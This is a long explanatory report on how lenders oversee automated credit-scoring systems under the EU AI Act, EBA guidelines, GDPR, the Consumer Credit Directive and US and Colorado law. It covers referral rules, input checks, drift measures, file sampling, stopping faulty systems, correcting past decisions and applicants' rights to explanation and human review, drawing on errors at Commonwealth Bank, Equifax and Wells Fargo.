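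The Article 27 assessment puts the lender's plan for human oversight in writing before the system scores the first applicant. The lender must notify the authority of the results, but Article 27 does not require it to wait for approval. The lender must also update the assessment if it considers that any of the listed elements has changed. A bank that halves its underwriting staff, or narrows the band of scores it refers to them, has changed its human oversight and should update the assessment, even if the software is the same.

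Two rules could make the assessment less useful. In similar cases, a lender may rely on an earlier assessment or on one the provider carried out, and a provider cannot know how rushed a particular bank's underwriters are. The lender must also describe its oversight "according to the instructions for use", so if the provider's instructions lack detail, the description may too.

Many lenders will already have written a data protection impact assessment, which the GDPR requires for processing that is likely to be risky for people. The new assessment complements it. The Act also requires the Commission's AI Office to produce a questionnaire template. The amended wording, as shown on the online reference page *Article 27*, provides for cross-references to the data protection assessment, so that lenders don't have to write everything twice.

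### Staff training after the 2026 amendment

Article 4 of the Act deals with AI literacy, meaning the skills and knowledge people need to use AI in an informed way and recognise its risks. It covers staff who work with any AI system, high-risk or not, including an underwriter who uses a general chatbot to summarise files. It has applied since 2 February 2025, according to the European Parliament, nearly three years before the other duties in this section.

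The Digital Omnibus weakened the AI literacy duty. The original text required providers and deployers to take measures "to ensure, to their best extent, a sufficient level" of AI literacy. According to Osborne Clarke's comparison of the two texts, they must now take measures to "support the development" of AI literacy, but need not guarantee that any individual reaches a specific level.

The change should matter little for underwriters who oversee a high-risk system, because Article 26 separately requires them to have the necessary competence and training. VDE linked that competence to Article 4 in February 2026, before the amendment, but Article 26 itself contains no such link. An hour's online course for the whole bank might now satisfy Article 4, but it would not teach an underwriter when a particular scoring model tends to be wrong.

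### Which duties banks can meet through existing rules

EU financial law already requires banks to have governance systems and internal controls and to keep records, and some of this counts towards the AI Act's requirements.

| Lender's duty | Does following banking governance rules satisfy it? |
|---|---|
| Monitor the system | Yes |
| Suspend a risky system and report it | Unclear |
| Keep logs | Partly: the logs go into the bank's existing records |
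| Follow the provider's instructions | No |
| Assign competent people with authority and support | No |
| Tell applicants about the system | No |
| Assess the impact on fundamental rights | No, but data protection work can be reused |

Under Article 26 of the Act, a bank fulfils "the monitoring obligation set out in the first subparagraph" by following its governance rules. That subparagraph also contains the duties to suspend use of the system and to report problems, and it is unclear whether following the governance rules fulfils those duties too. The cautious reading is that the bank still has to suspend and report, because the quoted text mentions only monitoring, and general governance rules wouldn't require a bank to warn its software vendor about a discriminatory model.

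The relief also applies only to financial institutions that must meet governance requirements under EU financial law. A furniture shop that offers its own credit may not qualify, and would then have to meet the monitoring duty directly.

The EBA compared the Act with banking law and found no equivalent relief for human oversight. Even a bank that has had override procedures and trained underwriters for decades must show that they provide what Articles 14 and 26 require.

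Banks may reasonably see this as duplication, since much of the evidence will be the same. It is still justified, because a prudential supervisor mainly wants to know whether the bank will get its money back. A model that wrongly refuses thousands of reliable applicants may leave the bank with a very safe set of loans, so controls designed to detect defaults could work well and never detect the wrongful refusals.

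### The EBA's guidelines on automated lending models

The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) already give banks fairly detailed instructions on automated lending. The guidelines have applied to new loans since 30 June 2021, according to an explanatory note from the EBA. They cover automated models of all kinds, including traditional scorecards, whether or not those count as AI. They also apply to any model that falls outside the AI Act because it was in service before December 2027.

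Automated lending was already common when the EBA wrote the guidelines. In its feedback on the public consultation, the EBA confirmed that lenders could use automatic models such as scorecards for small loans, subject to conditions.

*Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, a page in the online Open Risk Manual, reproduces the main passage. Lenders should understand a model's method, input data, assumptions, limitations and outputs. They should have procedures to detect and prevent bias, and be able to trace how an input led to an output. They should regularly check the quality of the results, including by backtesting. Backtesting compares the model's predictions with what borrowers later did, so it cannot reveal wrong refusals. Lenders should also have procedures for overriding the model and escalating difficult cases, as part of their ordinary process for deciding loans.

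Under the guidelines, as Open Risk Manual's *Credit Decision Making* sets out, the lender should state the powers and limitations of each human decision-maker and of any automated model. For example, a bank might let its model approve loans of up to €15,000 and reserve larger ones for underwriters. Staff given decision-making powers should have the training, expertise and seniority to match, which is close to what Article 26 requires of overseers.

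According to Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*, a bank's management body should understand how the bank uses technology to grant credit, where the technology's limits are and how it affects lending. If the bank will need explanations while a model is in use, it should consider developing an interpretable model, whose reasoning people can follow directly. The bank should also monitor the model continuously and fix problems in good time.

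The guidelines are in some respects more concrete than the AI Act, which doesn't mention backtesting in its oversight article or require a limit on what a model may approve. A bank that follows the guidelines properly will have done much of the practical work for Articles 14 and 26, but will still have to add what they lack, above all explicit attention to automation bias and an assessment of harm to applicants' rights.

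### What the texts leave open

None of these texts specifies how many cases people must review. Suppose two lenders each receive 100,000 applications a year, and software misreads the applicant's income in 1% of them, or 1,000 at each lender. If underwriters at the first lender check a random 2% of applications, they will see about 20 of the errors. If the second lender refers 30% to underwriters, they will see about 300. Both lenders could plausibly claim to have assigned human oversight to competent people.

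There is also no standard for how well reviewers must perform. If the second lender's underwriters are rushed and catch only one in five of the errors in the files they review, they correct 60 files, and 940 applicants still have the wrong income on record. If the first lender's underwriters are careful, they correct only 20 files, but they may also realise that all 20 errors come from the same payslip format. Repairing the software could then help everyone else. The second lender would look better if judged by the number of reviews, but the first lender's oversight may well be more useful.

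The strongest textual basis for a performance standard is the word "effectively" in Article 14(1), together with the aim of preventing or minimising risks. Oversight that almost never catches an error does not prevent or minimise them. However, Article 14(4) requires only that the system *enable* people to understand, interpret and override it, and a vendor can meet that requirement even if the underwriter then does nothing. Reading Article 14 as setting a performance standard seems better, because the abilities listed in Article 14(4) are there to implement the general requirement, not to replace it. But even on this reading, the Act gives no figure for how many errors reviewers must catch. A lender whose reviewers miss 95% of errors would have trouble defending them as effective, but the Act does not establish whether missing 50% would be acceptable.

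The third gap is that the Act does not expressly require a lender to test whether anyone catches the system's mistakes. A lender can show that it arranged for oversight by producing the vendor's instructions, its training records, its impact assessment and six months of logs, even if its underwriters accept whatever the system recommends.

The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification on highrisk AI general principles* (2026) promised separate guidelines on the requirements for high-risk systems and on the obligations of providers and deployers. The Commission's *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* listed both for 2026, along with the impact assessment template and guidance on how the Act fits with other EU law. None of these appears to have been published as of early December 2026. Once published, they will not bind the courts, but supervisors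 will probably use them.

The European technical standard on human oversight was still in development in October, according to the European Parliament. The published standard on quality management covers how a provider organises itself, so it does not specify how many files a bank's underwriters should read.

Bank supervisors may give lenders their first practical answers. In Insurance Journal's *Bank CEOs’ AI Obsession Collides With Warning From Watchdogs* (2026), Ruta Merkeviciute, the EBA's head of digital finance, said the EBA has been meeting national authorities to make sure that bankers adequately oversee work that AI increasingly handles. National financial supervisors will also do most of the enforcing of the AI Act against banks, so what they accept in those discussions could matter as much as the guidelines. Until lenders have those answers, each has to choose its own review rate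 and measure of reviewer performance, and be ready to justify them.

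## Overseeing a system that decides applications by itself

Lenders let software decide loans largely because they receive more applications than people could read. Du Pisanie, Budde and colleagues (2023) report in *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* that a typical South African bank can easily score more than 10,000 customers a month for a new product. Reviewing 10,000 applications for 20 minutes each would take about 3,300 hours. To review them all, the lender would need about 22 full-time underwriters, each spending 150 hours a month on files, and would gain little by automating.

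The people who oversee a system that decides loan applications by itself have to control the system as a whole and look closely at only a few cases. Before the software goes into use, they can restrict what it may decide. While it runs, they can watch its inputs and results, and afterwards they can check a sample of its decisions. Each of these controls misses faults that another would catch.

### Limits and referral rules

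The simplest control is a limit on the products and amounts the system can decide on, such as the €15,000 ceiling in the earlier example. This caps the damage from any one mistake. It protects less against a mistake the software repeats, because thousands of small wrong decisions can do as much harm as a few large ones.

A lender can also let the system approve loans but not refuse them. The US Federal Housing Administration, which insures mortgages, has rules close to this. Lenders put applications through its scoring tool, which returns either "Accept" or "Refer", according to *TOTAL Scorecard*, a page by the US Department of Housing and Urban Development. After an "Accept", the agency normally insures the loan without a manual underwriting review. After a "Refer", an underwriter must assess the application, and lenders may not approve or refuse anyone on the tool's result alone. A low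 score therefore delays an application, but only a person can refuse it. If a lender's system would otherwise refuse 2,000 people a month, reviewing them all would take four or five underwriters, which is expensive but far cheaper than reviewing every applicant.

Some applications that the tool accepts also go to an underwriter, for instance when the credit report contains errors. In 2013 HUD extended this to all loans where the applicant had both a credit score below 620 and debt payments above 43% of income.

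Referring applicants whose scores are close to the cut-off helps with finely balanced cases but does little about wrong data. Suppose a lender refers only scores between 540 and 620, and the software misreads a salary, lowering the applicant's score from 640 to 450. Because 450 is below the referral range, the system refuses the applicant without human review. Rules meant to catch errors should therefore cover the evidence as well as the score. If the applicant typed €2,900 on the form and the software read €2,090 from the payslip, the figures differ by 28%, and a rule that refers any gap above 10% would send the file to a person.

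Lenders also need rules for applicants unlike those the model learned from. The tree-based models many banks use cannot extrapolate beyond the values in their training data, as Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024) explain in *Fighting Sampling Bias*. If everyone in the training data had been in their job for at least a year, such a model treats someone who started last week like someone who started a year ago. The score doesn't show that the applicant falls outside the training data. The lender can catch such cases by recording the range of each input in the training data and referring anyone outside those ranges to a human reviewer.

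Some faults are so rare that only a specific rule is likely to find them. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a US regulator, found that the bank Wells Fargo had mistakenly classed about 190 mortgage borrowers as dead and therefore never considered them for easier loan terms between July 2013 and September 2018. The same mistake could also affect new applicants. Random checks would probably have missed all of these cases because there were so few over five years, but a rule requiring a person to confirm every recorded death would have taken little work.

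Each referral rule takes underwriters' time. Referring 5% of 10,000 applications means 500 files. At 20 minutes each, they take about 167 hours to review, slightly more than one underwriter can work in a month. If a lender keeps adding rules without adding staff, its underwriters will rush their reviews.

### Checking the inputs

Input checks compare the data the software used with what the applicant or a data supplier provided. *CBA pays $180,000 in penalties and will write off $2.5 million*, a notice by the Australian financial regulator ASIC, describes a mismatch of this kind at the Commonwealth Bank of Australia. From July 2011 to September 2015, a programming error affected the automated calculator that assessed whether some customers could afford an overdraft. The calculator used $0 instead of the housing costs these customers had declared, and a benchmark instead of their declared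 living expenses.

Plastow (2016) reported in *CBA fined, writes off $2.5m in loan balances* that Commonwealth Bank approved 9,577 people it should have refused and gave another 1,152 limits that were too high. The calculator was ordinary software, and a better scoring model would not have helped, because any model given the same wrong housing costs would have overestimated what these customers could afford. A daily count of applications with housing costs of zero would probably have exposed the fault early, since few adults have no housing costs.

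Lenders also depend on data they buy. Equifax, a large US credit bureau, changed its code on 17 March 2022, and some scores then relied on a fixed date instead of the current one. It corrected the fault on 8 April. By then it had given more than 600,000 people scores at least 10 points too low, including 139,000 whose scores were at least 25 points too low, according to a CFPB order of 2025. A lender with a cut-off of 620 would have refused someone whose correct score was 640 and whose faulty score was 615, even if its own model and staff had worked perfectly.

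Equifax counted the people affected by analysing how the faulty code had shifted their scores. A provider can make the same comparison before releasing an update. It can run a few thousand past applications through the old and new versions and have someone explain every large difference. This takes little staff time, because that person only has to read the cases that changed.

### Comparing approval rates

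A system can process every input correctly and still treat some groups badly. To detect this, the lender has to compare approval rates by sex, age, type of employment and any other characteristics it may lawfully record. One common measure is the approval rate of a disadvantaged group divided by that of other applicants. US employment regulators have long treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign.

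Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, tested several models on 20,000 applications to a digital lender in Southern Europe. A logistic regression approved a group disadvantaged by ethnicity and economic position at 0.67 times the rate of other applicants. At that ratio, a system that approves 60% of other applicants approves only 40% of this group. The gap appeared even though the model did not use any sensitive characteristics. A neural network predicted default more accurately but lowered the ratio to 0.58. Alcarva raised the ratio to 0.85 by changing the weight of cases in the training data, which slightly reduced accuracy.

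Groups may repay at different rates, so a low ratio does not prove that the system is making mistakes. Comparing only people who would repay is more informative. On that measure, the logistic regression approved the disadvantaged group 16.5 percentage points less often, which is much harder to defend. But a lender can compute this figure only for people whose repayment it has observed, which excludes everyone it refused.

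### Measuring drift

Lenders find out slowly whether a model still predicts well, because they usually have to wait about a year to see who defaults. For an earlier warning, they check whether current applicants still resemble those on whom they built the model. The most common measure is the population stability index (PSI). The lender divides applicants into bands, for instance by score, and compares each band's share of applicants then and now:

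PSI = Σ (*p* − *q*) × ln(*p*/*q*)

Here *q* is a band's share when the lender built the model, *p* is its share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The lender calculates this for every band and adds up the results. A band whose share has not changed adds zero, and a change in either direction adds a positive amount.

Take a lender that automatically refuses scores below 540 and automatically approves those above 620. The shares in this table are invented.

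| Score | Share then (*q*) | Share now (*p*) | *p* − *q* | ln(*p*/*q*) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 540 | 20% | 40% | 0.20 | 0.693 | 0.139 |
| 540 to 620 | 30% | 30% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Above 620 | 50% | 30% | −0.20 | −0.511 | 0.102 |
| **PSI** | | | | | **0.241** |

A lender that relies on the PSI alone could easily miss a sharp rise in refusals. By the usual rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial change. The change in the table therefore counts as small, even though automatic refusals have doubled from 2,000 to 4,000 a month. If the bottom band had grown only to 30% and the top band had shrunk to 40%, the PSI would be 0.06, which counts as no substantial change, although the system would be refusing 1,000 more people a month than before.

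du Pisanie and colleagues describe a measure that would catch it, the largest relative change in any band. In the table this is 100%, because the share below 540 has doubled. The lender chooses its own alarm threshold according to how much depends on the model. The drawback is that very small bands set off the alarm too easily.

The original proposal for this measure also suggested leaving out groups that cannot get credit anyway, since errors about them do not affect the bank's profits. That may suit a bank protecting its capital, but it removes the applicants who matter most to a lender that wants to find wrong refusals.

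The PSI thresholds are also crude because they ignore the number of applicants and bands. In *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022), the average PSI for one changed variable was above 0.25, but 27.5% of the simulated samples had a PSI below 0.25. A lender that drew one of those samples would have seen only a "small" change. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a standard error for the PSI, so lenders can test whether a change is larger than chance would explain.

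When samples are large, statistical tests can detect changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example with 100,000 customers in each period, where the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. A standard test finds strong evidence of a change, but most lenders wouldn't care about one that small. It seems best to use a test to rule out chance and then judge separately whether the change is big enough to matter.

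When the PSI rises, someone also has to find the cause. Suppose a model lowers the score of anyone with more than two recent credit enquiries, and a new lender runs credit checks on the whole population for a marketing campaign. The extra enquiry makes people look riskier, though nobody's finances have changed. The PSI would rise just as it would if riskier people had started to apply. It could also stay low while the model got worse, such as when inflation made the same kinds of applicants less able to repay. A fault present since the lender built the model is part of the baseline, so it never appears as drift.

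### Reviewing a random sample

Random file review can find long-standing faults. Each month the lender draws some finished decisions at random, and underwriters recheck the documents to see whether the system used the right facts and applied the lender's rules correctly.

Reviewers can learn a lot about a large number of decisions from a small random sample. If a share *e* of all decisions contain an error, the chance that *n* random files contain none is (1 − *e*)ⁿ. For 300 files and an error rate of 1%, that chance is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. So if reviewers find no errors in 300 files, the lender can be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%. When a sample has no errors, dividing 3 by the number of files gives approximately this upper limit. The result is nearly the same whether the lender makes 10,000 or 100,000 decisions a month. At 20 minutes a file, the review takes 100 hours,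 which is two-thirds of one underwriter's month.

Even with this result, the error rate could be just below 1%, which would mean almost 100 wrong decisions a month at this lender. To lower the limit from 1% to 0.1%, reviewers would have to check about 3,000 files without finding an error, which would take 1,000 hours. If they find one error in 300 files, the limit rises to about 1.6%, and they would have to check roughly 475 files in total, with no more than that one error, to get it back to 1%.

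The calculation also assumes that reviewers notice every error. If they notice half, 300 apparently clean files show only that the error rate is below 2%. Lenders can measure what share of errors their reviewers miss by giving them files with known errors.

A lender that cares about wrong refusals should draw a random sample of 300 files from the refusals alone. If the system refuses 20% of applicants, a random 300 files from all its decisions will include only about 60 refusals. Finding no errors among those 60 puts the upper limit on the error rate for refusals at 5%, or 100 of the 2,000 people refused each month. The lender can also investigate complaints, but they cannot replace a random sample, because applicants who complain are not typical and many people never learn that the lender used a wrong figure.

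The Australian overdraft error was probably common enough for such a review to find. Commonwealth Bank (2016) said the error affected about 11,000 people, fewer than 2% of its personal overdraft customers. If 1.5% of decisions had contained the error, a random sample of 300 files would have included four or five affected files on average, with about a 1% chance of including none. The reviewers would still have had to compare each customer's declared costs with the figure in the calculator, because every file would have seemed fine from the calculator's result alone.

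### Finding wrong refusals

File review can show that the system refused someone because of a misread payslip, but not whether a refused applicant whose data was correct would have repaid, because the lender never gave them a loan. The missing repayment data also distorts tests of the model on past borrowers, whom an earlier model had already rated as safe. In one of Kozodoi and colleagues' simulations, such a test predicted that 1.4% of newly accepted applicants would default, but about 21% did.

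The most direct remedy is to approve a few applicants at random and see whether they repay. Kozodoi and colleagues used data from Monedo, a lender that made small loans in Spain through a fully automated process. Monedo had approved 1,967 applications at random, including many it would normally have refused. Of these borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those it had accepted in the normal way.

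These figures allow a rough estimate of Monedo's wrong refusals, which the paper does not give. Monedo had historically accepted between 20% and 40% of applicants. If it accepted 30%, and *x* is the share of refused applicants who would have fallen behind, then

0.3 × 39% + 0.7 × *x* = 66%,

so *x* is about 78%, and the other 22% would have repaid. With acceptance rates of 20% and 40%, the share who would have repaid comes to 27% and 16%. The model was therefore right about most of the people it refused, but it still refused a large number of good borrowers. The estimate assumes that the random group resembled Monedo's usual applicants.

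An older experiment in South Africa tested applicants closer to the cut-off. Karlan and Zinman's *Expanding Credit Access* describes how a lender encouraged its loan officers to approve randomly chosen applicants whom it had narrowly rejected. The sample was 787 rejected applicants whom the lender considered potentially creditworthy, according to Innovations for Poverty Action, a research organisation. The extra loans were profitable, though much less so than loans to stronger applicants, according to J-PAL, a research network on poverty. So the lender's cut-off was too strict even for its own purposes. But the lender charged real interest rates of around 200% a year, which can make lending profitable despite many defaults, so a European bank could not assume the same result.

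Random approvals cost the lender money and can hurt borrowers. In the earlier car-loan example, approving the 100 applicants with a 20% risk of default would cost the lender €48,000 on average and leave about 20 people with debts they could not repay. Smaller loans reduce the lender's losses and the borrowers' debts, but reveal less, since someone who can repay €1,000 may not be able to repay €12,000.

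The law limits such experiments too. Under the Consumer Credit Directive of 2023, a lender may grant credit only if its assessment indicates that the applicant is likely to repay, so an EU lender could not approve a random share of all the applicants it would otherwise refuse. It could more plausibly experiment with applicants just below its cut-off. In the car-loan example, an applicant with a 15% risk of default is unprofitable but still likely to repay.

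Matched test applications make it possible to check the system without lending any money. The tester submits two applications that are identical except for one detail, such as the applicant's sex or the layout of the payslip, and compares the decisions. Because no underwriter is involved, a lender can run thousands of pairs on a copy of its system in an afternoon. If the same €2,900 salary leads to approval with one payslip layout and refusal with another, at least one of the decisions is wrong. Different results for men and women would point to discrimination. But a matched test cannot reveal a mistake the system makes on both applications, and it doesn't show whether a real applicant would have repaid.

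The lender can also check whether refused applicants who borrowed elsewhere repaid their loans, which a credit bureau may have on record. Lenders can sometimes buy such data, though *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* (2019) notes that this can be unrealistic for some lenders. An EU lender would also need a lawful reason to look up people who are not its customers. The data is also skewed, because the applicants who found another loan were probably the stronger ones, and they may have paid a higher rate that made repayment harder.

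Statistical guesses about whether refused applicants would have repaid are a poor substitute for observed repayment. Kozodoi and colleagues trained models on Monedo's data with different assumptions about refused applicants, then tested them on people Monedo had approved at random. They scored each model by how often it rated a defaulter as riskier than someone who repaid, where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A model that ignored refused applicants scored 0.798. Assuming that all of them would have defaulted lowered the score to 0.668, the worst of any method, while filling in their outcomes from credit bureau scores gave almost the same result as ignoring them. The researchers' own method reached 0.817, a small improvement that they could measure only because of the random approvals.

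### Stopping the system

The AI Act's rules on halting and suspending a faulty system leave the practical arrangements to the lender and the provider.

From at least 2011, the formulas Wells Fargo used to decide whether struggling homeowners qualified for easier mortgage terms overstated attorneys' fees, so the bank turned away some who should have qualified. According to the CFPB, the bank noticed the problem in late 2013 but concluded that it did not affect anyone's chances of qualifying. It tried to correct the fees anyway. In March 2018 it discovered that the correction had not worked and that it was still failing to offer some borrowers new terms. Fortune (2018) reported that the bank's count at the time was 870 wrong denials, about 545 of which ended in foreclosure.

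This formula applied to existing loans and wasn't an AI system for new ones, but a lender could easily repeat the mistakes with a scoring model. Someone decided that the error was harmless, and apparently nobody tested the correction properly. It would be safer to have a second person, outside the team that runs the model, decide whether a known error matters. That person should rerun past cases with the right figures instead of reasoning about the likely effect.

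A named person on each shift should have the power to stop the system without asking the sales department. Restarting it should require a second person's agreement and a successful test. Stopping should be easier than restarting because an unnecessary one-day stop loses the lender some business, while continuing with a serious fault can harm hundreds of people.

The lender should also decide in advance what will trigger a stop, since people under pressure tend to wait for more evidence. At 10,000 applications a month, the system decides about 333 a day. If it normally refuses 20%, chance alone would push the daily rate above 27% only about once in two years. Real applicants vary more than that from day to day, so a lender should adjust the figure to its own records. An invented set of triggers might look like this:

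| What overseers see | What they do |
|---|---|
| PSI above 0.1, or refusals rising for several weeks | Investigate while the system keeps running |
| More than 27% refused in one day | Hold all refusals until someone explains the rise |
| The system used a different income from the one on the document, in several files | Stop every decision that relies on that input |
| One error in the random sample | Search for similar files, and stop if the error repeats |

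The daily refusal rate would reveal a broken payslip reader within hours, but not one that misreads 1% of payslips. That fault affects only three or four people a day, too few to stand out from normal variation, so the lender has to rely on its input checks and random sample to find it.

### Applicants who are waiting

If a lender stops the system completely, the 333 applications that arrive each day need about 111 hours of underwriters' work. Three underwriters working seven hours each can handle 63 a day. The queue would grow by 270 a day and pass 1,800 within a week, even if they did nothing else.

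Often the lender can hold only some of the decisions. If a fault can only lower scores, any applicant the system still approves would have been approved without the fault, so the lender can let approvals go out and hold only the refusals. Even if the fault has doubled refusals to 40%, that leaves 133 files a day to hold instead of 333. If a fault can only raise scores, as in the Australian case, the lender should hold only the approvals.

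The lender can also switch back to an older model if it has kept one running, as many banks in the ECB's workshops did. An older scorecard may predict less well, but it is better than a broken system, provided it does not use the same faulty input. The lender has to keep the older model tested and ready, or it may no longer work when an emergency comes.

The lender should tell waiting applicants that there is a delay and roughly how long it will last. It should first handle applications from people with a deadline, such as someone about to lose a house purchase. Holding cases as a precaution can harm customers. When Wells Fargo suspected a fraudulent deposit, based largely on an automated detection system, it typically froze all of the customer's accounts. The CFPB found that customers went without their money for at least two weeks on average, and the bank had to compensate more than a million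 of them.

### Correcting past decisions

To correct wrong decisions it has already made, the lender has to establish when the fault began and ended, rerun every decision from that period with correct data, and identify which results change. It should then contact the affected applicants itself. Applicants can ask for a human review of a refusal, but those who do not know about the fault have little reason to ask.

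The obvious remedy for a wrong refusal is a new offer on the terms the applicant should have had. If that offer comes too late because the applicant has already taken a more expensive loan or lost the house, compensation is fairer. The lender should also correct anything it told a credit bureau, so that the mistake does not affect the applicant's next application.

Wrong approvals are harder to reverse, since demanding the money back would hurt the borrowers the lender should have turned down. Commonwealth Bank, for example, agreed to write off A$2.5 million in overdraft balances and paid A$180,000 in penalties.

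When a supplier makes the error, the correction has to pass through several companies. Equifax had fixed its scoring code by 8 April 2022, and by that summer it had notified lenders and insurers and offered to reimburse lenders for adjusting interest rates, according to National Mortgage News' *Equifax settles complaint of coding error impacting scores*. The offer could help people who had paid too much if their lender could identify them. It could not help applicants whom lenders had refused, because they had no interest rate to adjust.

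Cleaning up the data can take much longer than fixing the code. In a separate error, Equifax duplicated disputed debts in 46,400 people's files. The CFPB found that the company corrected the code in April 2022 but did not finish removing the duplicates until at least November, and found another 10,000 during the cleanup. At Wells Fargo, the number of affected accounts grew to about 3,200, and the bank agreed to pay roughly $77.2 million.

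A lender can correct old decisions only if it still has the original documents, the figures the software took from them, the version of the model and the cut-off that applied on the day. The AI Act's minimum of six months for system logs is too short for this. The Australian error lasted more than four years and the Wells Fargo error at least seven, so a lender that had deleted its records after six months could not have rerun most of the affected decisions. Data protection law does not let lenders keep personal data forever, but the need to correct wrong decisions is a good reason to keep it longer than six months.

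## Human review when an applicant contests a refusal

A refused applicant may notice an error that the lender's own checks missed, such as someone else's debt on their credit report. EU law lets many applicants ask why they were refused and have a person review the decision. Using these rights can correct individual mistakes and sometimes lead the lender to a fault that affected other people too. But the rights help only applicants who suspect something is wrong and ask.

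### Rights under the Consumer Credit Directive

Article 18 of the European Union's Consumer Credit Directive, *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), gives applicants the broadest right to a human review. If a creditworthiness assessment "involves" automated processing of personal data, the applicant can ask the lender for human intervention. The applicant can then obtain a clear explanation of the assessment, give their own view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The explanation must cover the logic and risks of the automated processing and its effect on the decision.

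"Involves" is much wider than the GDPR's "solely", so a lender whose underwriters decide with the help of a score still owes applicants an explanation and a review. Read literally, the right covers nearly every loan application, since few lenders assess applicants without some automated processing.

The lender must tell an applicant about a refusal without delay and, where relevant, refer them to debt advice. Where applicable, it must also say that it based the assessment on automated processing and explain the right to a human assessment and how to contest the decision. Under Article 19, a lender that refuses someone because of information in a credit database must disclose that information and which database it used.

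The Directive required member states to apply these rules from 20 November 2026, a year after the deadline for writing them into national law. Applicants rely on the national version, so the procedure can differ between countries. If a country misses the deadline for writing the rules into law, an applicant generally can't enforce the Directive against a private lender. The Directive doesn't cover mortgages, so home buyers depend on other laws.

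Article 18 leaves much of the review undefined. It sets no deadline and no qualifications for the reviewer, and doesn't require the reviewer to be new to the case. A review also doesn't entitle the applicant to a loan, because the lender may still lend only if the applicant is likely to repay.

### What the Court of Justice requires of an explanation

Article 15 of the GDPR gives applicants a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in a solely automated decision, so that they can contest it. The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted this phrase in a dispute over a phone contract costing €10 a month.

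In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (Court of Justice of the European Union, 2025, C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman a contract because of an automated assessment by the credit information firm Dun & Bradstreet. The firm cited trade secrecy and told her little more than that it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting". According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information the firm gave her showed very good credit standing, despite the refusal.

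The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to her data, however complex the system was. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, and let her understand which of her personal data the firm had used. Neither a complex formula nor a description of every step in the calculation would meet this requirement.

The judges suggested it could be enough to tell the applicant how far different data would have changed the result. A lender could write, for example, "We would have approved this loan if your monthly income had been €2,400." That is useful only if the letter also states the income the lender used. If the software had read €2,900 as €2,090, an applicant who saw only the €2,400 would wonder why her €2,900 was not enough, but she would spot the mistake if the letter also showed the €2,090.

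An expert appointed by the Austrian court wanted the firm to disclose more, including its formula and a list of other scores calculated by the same rule, so that the woman could check her own. The Court did not require this, but it limited firms' use of trade secrecy to withhold information. A firm that considers information secret must give it to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. Austrian law had excluded access as a rule whenever a trade secret was at stake, and the Court held that national law cannot do this.

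### Explanations under the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to a clear and meaningful explanation of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It applies when a lender bases a significant decision on a high-risk system's output, even if the AI didn't decide alone, and the applicant considers that the decision harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. It applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. Article 86 doesn't include a right to human review.

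Article 86 probably has no practical effect for loans until the high-risk rules start to apply in December 2027. The exemption for older systems probably covers Article 86 too.

### When an underwriter made the decision

Under EU law, an underwriter's involvement in a refusal makes little difference to the applicant's rights if the loan is an ordinary consumer loan, but a large difference if it is a mortgage. The table shows which law gives the applicant each right.

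| Who refused what | Right to an explanation | Right to a human review |
|---|---|---|
| A system refused a consumer loan | Consumer Credit Directive and GDPR | Consumer Credit Directive and GDPR |
| An underwriter with AI advice refused a consumer loan | Consumer Credit Directive | Consumer Credit Directive |
| A system refused a mortgage | GDPR | GDPR |
| An underwriter with AI advice refused a mortgage | AI Act, probably from December 2027 | No general EU right |

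Adding an underwriter to a mortgage decision can leave the applicant with fewer rights, because the GDPR's safeguards for automated decisions apply only when the decision is solely automated. The Mortgage Credit Directive requires the lender to tell the applicant about the refusal and, where applicable, that it was based on automated processing, but gives no right to a review. The GDPR's safeguards still apply if the underwriter relies so heavily on the score that the law treats the decision as solely automated, but the applicant can rarely tell how the underwriter worked. In either case, applicants keep their general GDPR rights to see their personal data and have errors corrected.

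If an underwriter has already considered the case, a second underwriter should do the review, because the first would probably reach the same answer from the same file. The lender's explanation needs to include the first underwriter's reasoning as well as the system's recommendation. The lender will have little reasoning to give if the first underwriter wrote only "agree with system".

### US notices and Colorado's right to a human review

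US federal law gives refused applicants a right to the reasons for the refusal but not to a human review. Under Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the lender must send an adverse-action notice within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The notice must give the specific main reasons or explain how to request them, and the lender can't just say that the applicant's score was too low. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act requires it to name the bureau and disclose any score it used. The applicant can then get a free copy of the report and dispute errors in it.

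These duties are the same whether a person or a system decided, so US lenders cannot avoid them by adding an underwriter. But an applicant given a reason such as "income insufficient" may still not learn that a payslip was misread, because the notice need not state the income figure.

As of early December 2026, Colorado is due to give applicants a right to human review on 1 January 2027, when the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* starts to apply. The state adopted the law in May 2026 to replace its 2024 AI law, which never took effect. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine noted in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that a legal challenge by the AI company xAI could delay the new law, but on 20 November Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* (2026) still gave 1 January as the starting date. According to the law firm Goodwin's summary, *Colorado Enacts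 Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), the new law also drops the old exemptions for banks and credit unions.

The Colorado law covers any automated output that "materially influences" a decision, so it applies to systems that advise on loans as well as those that decide. Within 30 days of a refusal, the lender must describe the system's role in plain language and explain the applicant's rights. The applicant can have wrong personal data corrected, though not the score itself, and can ask for a human review.

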